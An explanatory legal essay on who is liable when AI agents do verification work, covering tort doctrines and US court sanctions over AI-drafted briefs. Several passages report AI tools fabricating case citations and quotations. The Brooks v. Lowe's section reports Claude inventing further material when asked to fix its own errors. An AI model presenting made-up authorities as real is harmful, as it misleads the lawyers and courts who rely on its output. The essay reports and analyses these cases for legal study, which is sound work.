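# Who bears responsibility when verification work is delegated to AI agents

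## How the law assigns responsibility for work done by someone else

Verification means checking whether something is correct and meets the relevant standard. Lawyers verify the citations in a brief before they file it, drug makers verify their production records, and programmers verify one another's code. Much of this checking is now done by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a human directing each step. When an AI agent misses an error and someone is harmed, a court or regulator still has to decide which person or company is responsible.

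The rules for assigning responsibility for someone else's work are mostly old. Judges in England and the United States developed them, in broadly similar form, for employees, builders, hospital staff and junior lawyers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, explains how they apply to AI in England in its legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it. The European Union dropped a planned directive on liability for AI, so compensation claims there still depend mainly on the law of each member state.

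### One letter and the people behind it

Suppose a company runs a private hospital and sends each patient home with a letter listing their medicines and doses. One AI agent drafts the letter from the patient's records, a second checks the draft against the drug chart, and a pharmacist employed by the company signs it. In one letter, the drafting agent writes a dose ten times too high. The checking agent passes it, the pharmacist signs it, and the patient takes the tablets and suffers lasting kidney damage. The company is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI systems in its own work. The firms that sold it the agents are the suppliers.

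The patient's lawyer would probably start with negligence, which means harming someone to whom one owes a duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The UK Supreme Court said in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) that liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) depends in principle on a personal breach of duty, so the patient has to show that some particular person or company was careless. A pharmacist who signed without opening the drug chart is the obvious candidate. One who compared every dose with the chart, but missed the error because the chart itself was wrong, was probably not negligent. The company may itself have been careless too, for instance if it put the agents to work without ever testing them on doses. Using a machine is not careless in itself, and the Taskforce, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, warned that professionals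 might be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

Negligent selection is a company's own failure to take reasonable care in choosing those who do its work, and negligent supervision is its failure to take reasonable care in training, watching and controlling them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply both ideas to AI agents under American law. If the hospital company bought the drafting agent without looking into how it performs, that is a problem of selection. If the drafting agent then picked the checking agent by itself, they treat the choice as more likely a matter of supervision. Many American courts require proof that the supervised person committed a wrong before they will find negligent supervision. This requirement is hard to apply to software, but the patient can usually plead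 the same facts as ordinary negligence in the use of a tool.

The company's arrangements for the pharmacist also matter. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that human oversight is meaningful only when the overseer has the information, authority and time to stop a mistake before it does harm. This is their view of what the law should require, but a patient's lawyer would probably look for the same three things if the company had given one pharmacist three hundred letters to sign in a shift.

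Under vicarious liability, a company pays for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employee, even if the company itself was careful. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), a court first asks whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer is employment or something close to it, and then examines the connection between that relationship and the wrong. Signing discharge letters is the pharmacist's job, so if she was negligent, the company is liable. If she was not, she committed no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable, even though two machines in a row got the letter badly wrong. The Taskforce likewise concluded that vicarious liability can arise from a person's negligent misuse of AI but not from the conduct of the AI tool itself. Gabison and Xian, however, think the doctrine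 may suit the more autonomous agents.

An independent contractor is someone hired to produce a result who is not an employee, and the hirer is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. If the staff of an outside pharmacy firm, rather than the checking agent, read the letters carelessly, the patient would have a claim against the firm under this rule. The hospital company would be liable only for its own faults, such as choosing a firm with a bad record. American courts look at the contract and at how much control the hirer exercised to decide whether someone is a contractor or an employee.

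The supplier of the checking agent is a poor fit for the contractor's role, because it may have had no involvement after selling the tool, while the hospital company decides what information the tool receives and what happens to its output. A patient who wants to sue the supplier would more naturally allege that it was negligent in building the agent or that the product was defective. American product liability law lets an injured person sue any business in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness, but software is hard to classify because it has features of both a product and a service.

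The contractor rule does not protect someone who holds a nondelegable duty. They may give the work to others, but they remain responsible for any breach. In *Woodland*, which concerned a pupil injured in a swimming lesson taught by a contractor's staff, the UK Supreme Court described this as a duty not only to be careful but to ensure that whoever does the work is careful. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients. The discharge letter is arguably part of the treatment, in which case the company is liable for an outside pharmacy firm's carelessness as if it were its own. The Taskforce applied the same reasoning to AI, concluding that the holder of the duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI causes, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. English courts limit these duties to special relationships, chiefly those in which a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care, so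 a company would not normally owe one to a stranger who relied on its market report.

Under a signature certification rule, signing a document asserts that the signer has made a stated check, which makes the pharmacist directly responsible. Suppose a regulation provided that her signature certifies that the doses are right "after reasonable inquiry", a phrase used in American court rules. Reasonable inquiry is the check that a competent person would have made, so her sincere belief that the letter was fine would not be a defense. Some rules of this type allow a sanction against the signer's firm, so the company's position would depend on the wording.

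The last step is contribution, in which someone who has paid for a harm claims against another party who is also responsible for it. In England, these claims are made under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports the Taskforce's conclusion that a defendant who is liable under a nondelegable duty may seek a contribution from the party actually at fault, such as the AI's developer. So the hospital company could pay the patient and then pursue a supplier. It could in principle pursue the pharmacist too, if she was negligent, though employers rarely do. This second claim doesn't affect the patient's compensation, so the company bears the risk that the supplier is bankrupt. The company can try to reduce that risk in advance by negotiating an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover its losses. English judges were already recommending indemnities in the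 1880s to people who hired builders.

### Two meanings of "nondelegable"

Courts use "nondelegable" for two rules that have opposite effects on a company that wants to use an AI checker. In *Woodland*, the UK Supreme Court said that the work "may well be delegable, and usually is", so delegating it is not in itself wrong. But in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court used the word for the responsibility of a lawyer who signs a court paper under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing, the lawyer represents that he has personally applied his own judgment to the paper, and he cannot leave that judgment to "some trusted subordinate".

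So there are really three arrangements to keep apart, counting the ordinary one in which nothing is nondelegable:

- **The person must do the task personally.** If the pharmacist's signature certifies that she has compared the doses with the chart, the second agent's comparison is no substitute, however accurate it is. She may well use its output as a guide to where to look. At some point, though, reading the agent's report stops being her own check, and most of the difficult cases about AI and signatures turn on where that point lies.
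- **The task may go to someone else, but liability stays.** This is the hospital company's position toward its patient. It is free to have the letters checked by staff, by an outside firm or by an AI agent, and it pays if the checking is careless.
- **Both the task and the liability may pass.** A local education authority in England once hired a taxi firm to take children to school. The court dismissed a claim against the authority for the firm's negligence, because the authority's duty was only to arrange the transport and pay for it. It had no duty to do the driving.

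The rules for independent contractors fit AI agents badly. If a company passes work to a taxi firm, a person injured by the firm's carelessness can sue the firm. If it passes work to software, there is no contractor to sue, and the supplier is liable only if it was at fault or sold a defective product. The company itself may owe the injured person nothing if it had no nondelegable duty, chose its agents sensibly, supervised them reasonably, and had an employee who read the document with proper care. In that case, there may be nobody liable at all, even though a human contractor would have been liable for the same carelessness.

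The hospital's duty and the signer's also differ in what they require. A nondelegable duty in tort amounts to a guarantee that whoever does the work will do it with care, but not that the work will cause no harm. Lord Blackburn drew this distinction in 1883, in a case about a builder who cut into a shared wall. The owner of the house had to see that "reasonable skill and care" went into the work, but did not have to ensure absolutely that the neighbour's wall would survive. (It is harder to say what it means for a machine to fall short of reasonable care, since the idea of care comes from human conduct.) Under a signature rule, by contrast, the court usually looks at what the signer did before signing.

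A false certificate and liability for harm to patients can each occur without the other. If the pharmacist checks thoroughly but misses an error because an outside laboratory carelessly misreported a blood test, her statement that she checked is true, but the hospital may still be liable. If she signs two hundred letters unread and every dose happens to be right, no patient has a claim, but she may have made two hundred false certificates. A company that measures its AI checker only by its error rate is therefore tracking harm to patients and can miss false certificates entirely.

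### Paying, losing a licence, and deserving blame

Being responsible can have several consequences, which often fall on different people. Liability, as used so far, is an obligation to compensate the injured person. In the discharge-letter case, the company and its insurer will bear most of it, even if the pharmacist was the careless one.

The body that licenses pharmacists handles professional discipline. It can warn the pharmacist, suspend her or remove her from the register, even over the unread letters that harmed nobody. The company's payment to the patient does not settle her disciplinary case. Separately, a public authority can impose a regulatory penalty on the company, such as a fine or a restriction on its licence, for breaking the rules on how a hospital must run, for example by having no working procedure for checking doses. The fine does not normally go to the patient.

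Courts impose penalties too, on the lawyers who appear before them, and *Pavelic* shows how far a penalty can drift from compensation. The trial judge had imposed a $100,000 sanction on a law firm over a forgery claim that its lawyer had not properly investigated. The US Supreme Court accepted that the firm would normally have more money than the lawyer, so that sanctioning the firm would better repay the other side. It reversed the order against the firm anyway, because the purpose of the rule was to punish the signer and not to reimburse anyone. (An amendment in 1993 has since allowed sanctions against firms as well.)

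Moral blame does not reliably match how the law assigns responsibility. A company that is vicariously liable may have done nothing wrong. The manager who decided that one pharmacist could sign three hundred letters in a shift may deserve the most blame, yet never pay anything or appear before a tribunal. Even if the pharmacist is responsible because she signed, she will not necessarily be the one who pays, and the fault may not be mainly hers.

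### Why the AI agent cannot answer for its own work

Under current law, none of these consequences can fall on the drafting agent or the checking agent. The Taskforce concluded that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. They also have no licence for a professional body to withdraw. Even if a machine could deserve moral blame, blaming it would not compensate the patient.

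Calling the checker an "agent" does not create a second party who shares the hospital company's responsibility. In law, agency is a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the consent of both. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from this definition and argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, so applying agency law to them directly is a mistake. They would instead use that law as a list of harms for engineers to design against.

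A legal person does not have to be human, and the hospital company is one example. Legislatures could in theory give AI systems a similar status, backed by assets or insurance, but several American states have moved to rule that out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) that have passed laws denying AI legal personhood or making related declarations, and lists keeping humans accountable for harm among the motives. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

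In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about a fare, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

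## Five lawyers sign a brief that none of them checked: Lexos v. Overstock

Rule 11, the signature certification rule at issue in *Pavelic*, applies to papers that lawyers file in U.S. federal civil cases. In July 2025, five lawyers signed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had misquoted, misdescribed or made up. Only one of them knew that the citations came from a chatbot, and none had looked them up. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* that all five had broken the rule.

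### How the citations got into the brief

Lexos sued the retailer Overstock for infringing three patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. The two sides had agreed on a definition of "cursor image", but Lexos's technical expert left out half of it. Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony and argued that Lexos could not prove infringement without it, which made Lexos's response important.

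Sandeep Seth wrote that answer. He had practised law for more than thirty years and worked alone with one paralegal. His mother and aunt were both dying at the time. After his first draft, he asked ChatGPT to find helpful decisions. After his second, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion. He put the results into the brief without looking them up, though he later declared that he had meant to, and he did not tell his colleagues where they came from.

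Michael Doell, an associate at the Texas firm Buether Joe & Counselors, added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and suggested small typographical fixes. He did not review the law, and his seniors had not asked him to. Christopher Joe, the firm's managing member and the lead lawyer in the case, never looked at the document. Neither did Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer at the firm, who was working on a different motion and was abroad on a family holiday when the brief was filed. David Cooper, the local counsel, saw it last. Lawyers from other states cannot file directly in the Kansas federal court, so a Kansas lawyer has to sign and file with them. Cooper received the draft on the day it was due, read it through, noticed nothing odd and filed it.

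Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems in the brief. It cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. The case number belonged to a Social Security appeal over which Robinson had presided. The brief also cited a real decision for nearly the opposite of what the appeals court had done, which was to uphold the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on a wrong definition. A quick search of a legal database would have shown that *Hockett* did not exist, but finding the second error required reading the decision, including a footnote.

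Overstock's lawyers did that work and attached a table of the errors to their reply. Eight days later, Seth asked for permission to file a corrected brief. Robinson learned of the problem only when she reached that request several months later. She refused to let Lexos substitute new authorities but accepted a version with the bad citations removed, which left three of the original case citations. She also ordered every lawyer who had signed the brief to explain himself under penalty of perjury.

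### What the five signatures certified

Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so they do not guarantee that the paper states the law correctly. But citing an invented decision is good evidence that the lawyer made no proper inquiry.

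The Kansas court judges the inquiry by whether a reasonable attorney admitted to practise there would have filed the document. All five lawyers stressed in their declarations that they had not acted in bad faith, but this could not help them because the standard is objective.

Not knowing that Seth had used ChatGPT did not excuse the other four lawyers, either. Robinson found nothing wrong in itself with using AI for legal research. The breach was the failure to verify the citations, which a lawyer must do whether or not he has reason to doubt them. The four would have been in the same position if Seth had made up the decisions himself.

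Kula and Joe relied on Seth's overall responsibility for the brief and on their firm's ban on AI, Doell relied on Seth's seniority, and Cooper relied on both Seth and Doell. Robinson treated this reliance as delegating a duty that a signer cannot delegate. For Kula and Joe, she drew on an earlier Wyoming case, which said that making no inquiry is never reasonable, however experienced the colleague. Cooper's case is harder because he had read every page. But reading a brief for its sense does not reveal whether a decision exists, and he had once tracked down and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier filing for the same client. The court also places more trust in papers that a local lawyer vouches for, and its rules require a local lawyer like Cooper to take a meaningful part in the case.

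Robinson did not have to decide what would have happened if one of the five had done the checking. She wrote that "blind reliance" on another attorney can be a violation, which seems to leave room for reliance that is not blind. For example, Cooper might have asked who had checked the citations and seen copies of the decisions. But she also wrote that every signer had a nondelegable duty to inquire into the authorities. Read strictly, that duty would require all five lawyers to look up the same dozen cases at the client's expense.

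She answered this worry by saying that lawyers who have not reviewed a brief need not sign it. But not signing may not protect them. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a 2025 Oklahoma federal case that Robinson cites repeatedly, the court held that responsibility under Rule 11 extends to all attorneys of record. It imposed a $2,000 fine on a lawyer who had not signed, and only a $1,000 fine on a lawyer who had signed without reviewing.

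### Equal breach, unequal sanctions

Rule 11 treats the violation and the penalty as separate questions. A judge may impose only what is enough to deter the lawyer, or others in the same position, from repeating the conduct, and must consider each lawyer's relative fault. Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers, then considered each one individually.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Sanction beyond the admonishment | What weighed with the judge |
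|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Wrote it with ChatGPT | $5,000 fine; loss of permission to appear in the Kansas court; must report himself to the authorities that license him and file new checking procedures | Most at fault; used a tool he did not understand |
| Kula | Signed it unread | $3,000 fine | Accepted no responsibility |
| Joe | Lead lawyer; signed it unread | $3,000 fine; must file checking procedures for his firm | Accepted no responsibility; managed the firm |
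| Cooper | Read it, signed it and filed it | $1,000 fine | Admitted his duty and changed his practice |
| Doell | Made small edits and signed | None | Junior; his seniors had put him in an untenable position |

Seth asked Judge Robinson to blame only him. She was sympathetic about his family, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or for help from any of his colleagues. He also weakened his case somewhat by writing that about 95% of the brief was the work of a human. When Robinson compared the two versions, she found that all the citations had come from ChatGPT except the generic ones on the standard for expert evidence.

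The fines only partly reflected each lawyer's role. Cooper did more than Kula to put the brief before the court, yet he was fined a third as much. Robinson gave heavy weight to his admission that he should have checked the brief and his decision to stop sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year. Kula and Joe pointed to their firm's ban on AI, but this did not impress her, because a ban with no training, enforcement or checking step doesn't catch false citations, and this one did not bind co-counsel from another firm. Seth's promise never again to use AI to find case law also fell short, because the procedures she ordered the two men to file concern the accuracy of citations, whatever their source.

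Other judges have rewarded candor. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*, in August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction a lawyer who had overlooked a one-page section of an AI-drafted brief that gave the wrong definition of a patent term. He had promptly told the other side and the court, and the brief contained no invented cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer whose brief contained sixteen fabricated quotations to pay $2,500, and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming about using AI.

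### From the signer to the firm

The duty that Cooper and Kula breached was added to Rule 11 decades after the rule took effect. Rodriguez (2026) traces the changes in *Harboring No Hallucinations*. Under the original 1938 rule, lawyers certified that they had "good ground" for a pleading. Courts looked for subjective bad faith before finding a violation, and they rarely imposed sanctions in the first forty years. In 1983 the US Supreme Court, which approves changes to the federal rules, replaced these standards with a duty of reasonable inquiry and an objective test. It also made sanctions compulsory and allowed them to include the other side's legal fees.

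*Pavelic*, the 1989 decision that put the sanction on the individual signer and not his firm, belongs to this stricter period. Lawyers complained that the 1983 version was too harsh and discouraged new legal theories. The 1993 amendments made sanctions optional again and gave lawyers a "safe harbor" of 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper before an opponent's motion for sanctions goes to the judge. They also made a law firm jointly responsible, except in exceptional circumstances, for violations by its partners, associates and employees, but they kept the signer's personal duty.

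The change made little difference in *Lexos*. Robinson had ordered only the individual lawyers to explain themselves, and she fined no firm. She dealt with Buether Joe through its managing member instead. The clause also would not have made the firm responsible for Seth's violation, because he was not its partner, associate or employee. Outside co-counsel is somewhat like an independent contractor, and the firm risked sanctions only because its own lawyers had signed the brief.

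Rule 11 of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, has a nearly identical clause saying that a firm "must" share responsibility. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, cited *Lexos* when she ordered a signer and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show why she should not sanction them for false statements of law that an AI tool had put into a brief. She reasoned that the errors might reflect the firm's training and supervision. According to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), she fined the signer $2,500 in November 2026 but decided not to penalise the firm.

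### When the judge raises the problem

Robinson acted on her own initiative, and federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge has to find in that situation. The safe harbor, which lets a lawyer avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper, applies only when an opponent asks for sanctions. The committee that drafted the 1993 amendments noted that judges would ordinarily act on their own initiative only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

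The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, concludes from this that a judge acting alone must find bad faith. The Ninth Circuit has also adopted the contempt comparison. Robinson followed the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas and approved the ordinary objective standard in 2007. Rodriguez favors the objective standard and argues that the rule's text and recent history give little support to a bad-faith requirement.

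The outcome for all five lawyers would probably have been different if Lexos had sued in New York. If Overstock had served a motion for sanctions there, Seth's request to correct the brief, made within eight days, might well have brought everyone into the safe harbor. If a New York judge had then acted on her own initiative, she would have had to find bad faith. Robinson accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive her, and the other four did not know about the false citations. The New York judge could still have referred the lawyers to disciplinary authorities, but perhaps none of them would have paid a fine under Rule 11.

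A fair argument for the Second Circuit's rule is that a lawyer who gets no chance to withdraw a paper should not be punished for mere carelessness. Lawyers need some freedom to argue that a court should change the law, so this argument is more persuasive for adventurous legal theories than for invented cases. By the time anyone withdraws an invented case, the other side has usually paid someone to look for it. Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to apply one objective standard everywhere, take invented authorities out of the safe harbor, and make it easier for opponents to recover their costs. Overstock's lawyers found the errors in *Lexos* but could not receive their fees through Robinson's order, because Rule 11 does not allow a fee award when the judge acts without a motion.

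### Local counsel, junior lawyers and staff

A November 2026 ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware seems at first to reject the way Robinson treated Cooper. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors.

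Cooper had also received his draft on the last day and admitted his duty. But both judges found that local counsel had breached that duty. They differed on whether a frank admission was enough without a fine, which is up to the individual judge, so the Delaware ruling leaves the main holding of *Lexos* intact. It does weaken the deterrent, because a local lawyer who signs a last-minute draft without checking it can now hope to avoid a fine by apologising.

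The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) had dealt with a similar case in January, in which a lawyer from outside the district and her local counsel both signed papers with several false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

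In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris was appealing his sentence in a drug case. His court-appointed lawyer relied on a staff member to upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and CoCounsel produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. When he filed the brief, the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results". It cited real authorities, but three of its quotations appeared in none of them, and it misdescribed the outcome of one decision and the reasoning of another. The case shows that a lawyer can work hard on an AI draft without verifying it.

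The judges removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. These sanctions were severe by that spring's standards. In *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, Bobb (2026) contrasts them with *Dec v. Mullin*, in which the Seventh Circuit only admonished a lawyer whose few false citations had not affected the result. Neither court required a finding of bad faith.

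One phrase in *Farris* seems to conflict with *Lexos*. The Sixth Circuit faulted the lawyer for relying on staff "rather than himself or another attorney" to supervise the AI's work, which suggests that another attorney's check might have been enough. In *Lexos*, Robinson held that four of the five lawyers were wrong to rely on another attorney. But the two decisions rest on different rules. *Farris* concerns the professional duties of competence, candor and supervision, and the judges did not need to say what a signature under Rule 11 certifies. Three weeks before *Farris*, the same appeals court was stricter in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, saying that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

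The Chancery case suggests how a court might treat a check by another lawyer. The signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Will had already written that counsel cannot discharge the duty "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program", and she fined him even though one of his checkers was a lawyer. This favors the strict reading of *Lexos*, but not conclusively, because his first correction may also have influenced the fine. It had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

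### Would a separate AI certificate help?

Four of the five lawyers in *Lexos* did not know there was AI output to check. A compulsory declaration about AI might address that problem, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered one. Its proposed rule would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court received thirteen comments, and many commenters argued that existing rules already imposed this duty. It posted a reminder on its website instead of adopting the rule, as Elrod recounts.

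The certificate would have made little difference in *Lexos*. Doell, Joe, Kula and Cooper could all have ticked the first box sincerely, and they would all have been wrong. The second box requires less than Rule 11 does, because a paralegal's review would satisfy it. Some lawyers have since used AI to do the checking as well, which the proposal did not clearly address. A lawyer who misquotes a case without using AI does the same damage but would have nothing to declare. A magistrate judge's guidelines at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), more simply start from the certification that Rule 11 already attaches to every filing.

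There are two better arguments for a certificate. Raymond Brescia, whose work Rodriguez discusses, thinks disclosure rules usefully complement sanctions because they act before the harm occurs. Having to tick a box might have made Seth stop or Cooper ask him a question. A certificate could also matter in courts that require bad faith, because a lawyer who declares that someone checked the citations, knowing nobody did, has lied, not just been careless.

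The existing rules are not deterring enough lawyers. Elrod concedes that the problem is getting worse. She cites a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, which by 18 February 2026 listed 239 cases of AI-invented material filed by lawyers in the United States. Requiring one more signature might not help with people who already sign without checking. Before it decided *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit made the lawyer produce a copy of every authority he had cited, from Westlaw or LexisNexis. If courts required those copies at the time of filing, someone would at least have to find the cases.

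### Opposing counsel and judges

Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations, although Rule 11 does not require a lawyer to certify the other side's brief. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations in September 2025. The court also refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not spotted the fabrications. Two months later, a Minnesota court wrote that judges should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, but it declined to sanction the lawyer who had missed them because he had cited none himself.

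Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. That seems right under Rule 11, because such a lawyer has certified nothing false. Withholding a favor such as a fee award is easier to defend, and it gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' filings. Courts can also reward lawyers who do check. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Lawyers who find such errors don't have to raise them privately first. When the signer in the Chancery case complained that his opponents had gone straight to the court, Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate.

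Rule 11 does not cover a judge's signature, because it applies to papers that lawyers and parties present to a court. Judges have their own code of conduct, and in February 2026 a committee of the federal judiciary issued guidance on AI with a section on accuracy and the need for verification. Choe-Groves quotes an appeals court acknowledging that "judges themselves" have made missteps with AI. Neither the code nor the guidance gives the parties a sanction to ask for. If a judge signs an order that relies on an invented case, the parties' main remedy is to appeal.

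An appeal over fake citations can fail even when the court agrees that the cases don't exist. In a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases as real, and the trial court adopted it. The second lawyer's client appealed. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the fake cases, but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

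## When the checker is also an AI: Brooks v. Lowe's

Nobody had checked the citations in *Lexos*, but in *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers LLC* a person checked a brief and found false quotations. The brief still reached a federal court in Louisiana with invented material in it, because the lawyer left the corrections to the AI model that had made the mistakes.

### A correction that nobody read

The plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to write the brief. A human law clerk reviewed the draft and found that Claude had made up quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and trusted it to fix them. According to Judge Jerry Edwards's May 2026 order, Claude made up more material in response, and Wilkins filed that version without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* quotes the order at length.

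Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000. He praised Wilkins's candor but followed other federal courts in holding that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on. He wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse. Wilkins could not have claimed ignorance anyway, because his clerk had just shown him the problem.

The clerk's check was good, but it covered only the first draft. Each correction was new text from a source that had just proved unreliable, so it needed the same check. This would probably have been quick, because the clerk already knew which passages were wrong.

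Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would make a final check of every citation in future briefs. Edwards commended Wilkins's remedial measures, even though this human need not be Wilkins. The promise is looser than the strict reading of *Lexos*, under which every signer must look into the authorities, but a judge's praise for a remedy is weak evidence of what the rule requires. Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026) reports that Lowe's had asked Edwards to extend his order to explain from two attorneys to their whole firm, which it accused of habitually misstating the law.

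### Briefs that went through several AI tools

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 after he relied on AI to check his briefs. According to the opinion, he wrote first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake. The court held that lawyers cannot delegate the checking of citations "to AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology".

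Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". He works for the same court but was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that each platform received properly formatted citations and could not detect that they were fake. This is plausible for a chatbot that works from memory, although the court did not describe what the other platforms had reported. His conclusion is too broad as a general rule, because an AI tool connected to a legal database can look a case up.

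A tool of that kind apparently did not help Glenn Ellis, a lawyer in the Washington, D.C. case *Smith v. Athena Construction Group*. His brief cited nine decisions, and all nine citations were wrong in some way. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025) reports that Ellis suspected that two AI writing aids, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, had inserted errors that the legal research tool Lexis+ AI then failed to catch. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found that Ellis had relied exclusively on an AI research tool and had not checked its output. His order does not discuss a cite-checker, so he gave Ellis no credit for using one and did not decide whether a careful lawyer may rely on one.

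Mehta acted under a federal statute that makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings if they were at least reckless. He ordered Ellis to pay the other side's fees for a motion and a reply brief. Ellis's co-counsel, Catherine Dorsey, had reviewed and signed the brief without verifying its citations, and she told the judge she had no reason to suspect them. The same excuse failed in *Lexos*, but Mehta did not sanction her. The higher threshold of recklessness may explain the difference.

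The most direct ruling on AI checkers is *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, issued in New York in February 2026. Steven Feldman, a lawyer, told Judge Katherine Polk Failla that he had put a brief through three rounds of AI review, and that the review had introduced the false citations. By his count, 14 of the brief's 60 cases did not exist. He then filed two more papers with false citations despite the judge's warnings. Failla rejected his account as incoherent and found that he had acted in bad faith. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them. She entered a default judgment against his client, which lost the case because of his conduct.

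### Could an AI check ever be a reasonable inquiry?

These rulings leave little room today for lawyers to rely on an AI to check citations. When lawyers sign a brief, they certify their own belief that the law supports it, and they form that belief by reading the decisions. A lawyer who has seen only a report that all citations passed has formed a belief about the software instead. The court in *Noland* also noted that a competent attorney would carefully check citations prepared by a law clerk, an intern or another attorney. On this view, the objection is to delegation in general, so a more accurate machine does not remove it.

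The opposing argument is that Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry and does not mention reading the cited decisions. What is reasonable depends on competent practice, which changes with the available tools. Lawyers already use software called citators to learn whether a later court has overruled a decision, without reading every later case to make sure. If an AI checker opened each cited decision, compared the quotations with it, and missed fewer errors in tests than a tired junior lawyer, competent lawyers might come to rely on it as they rely on citators.

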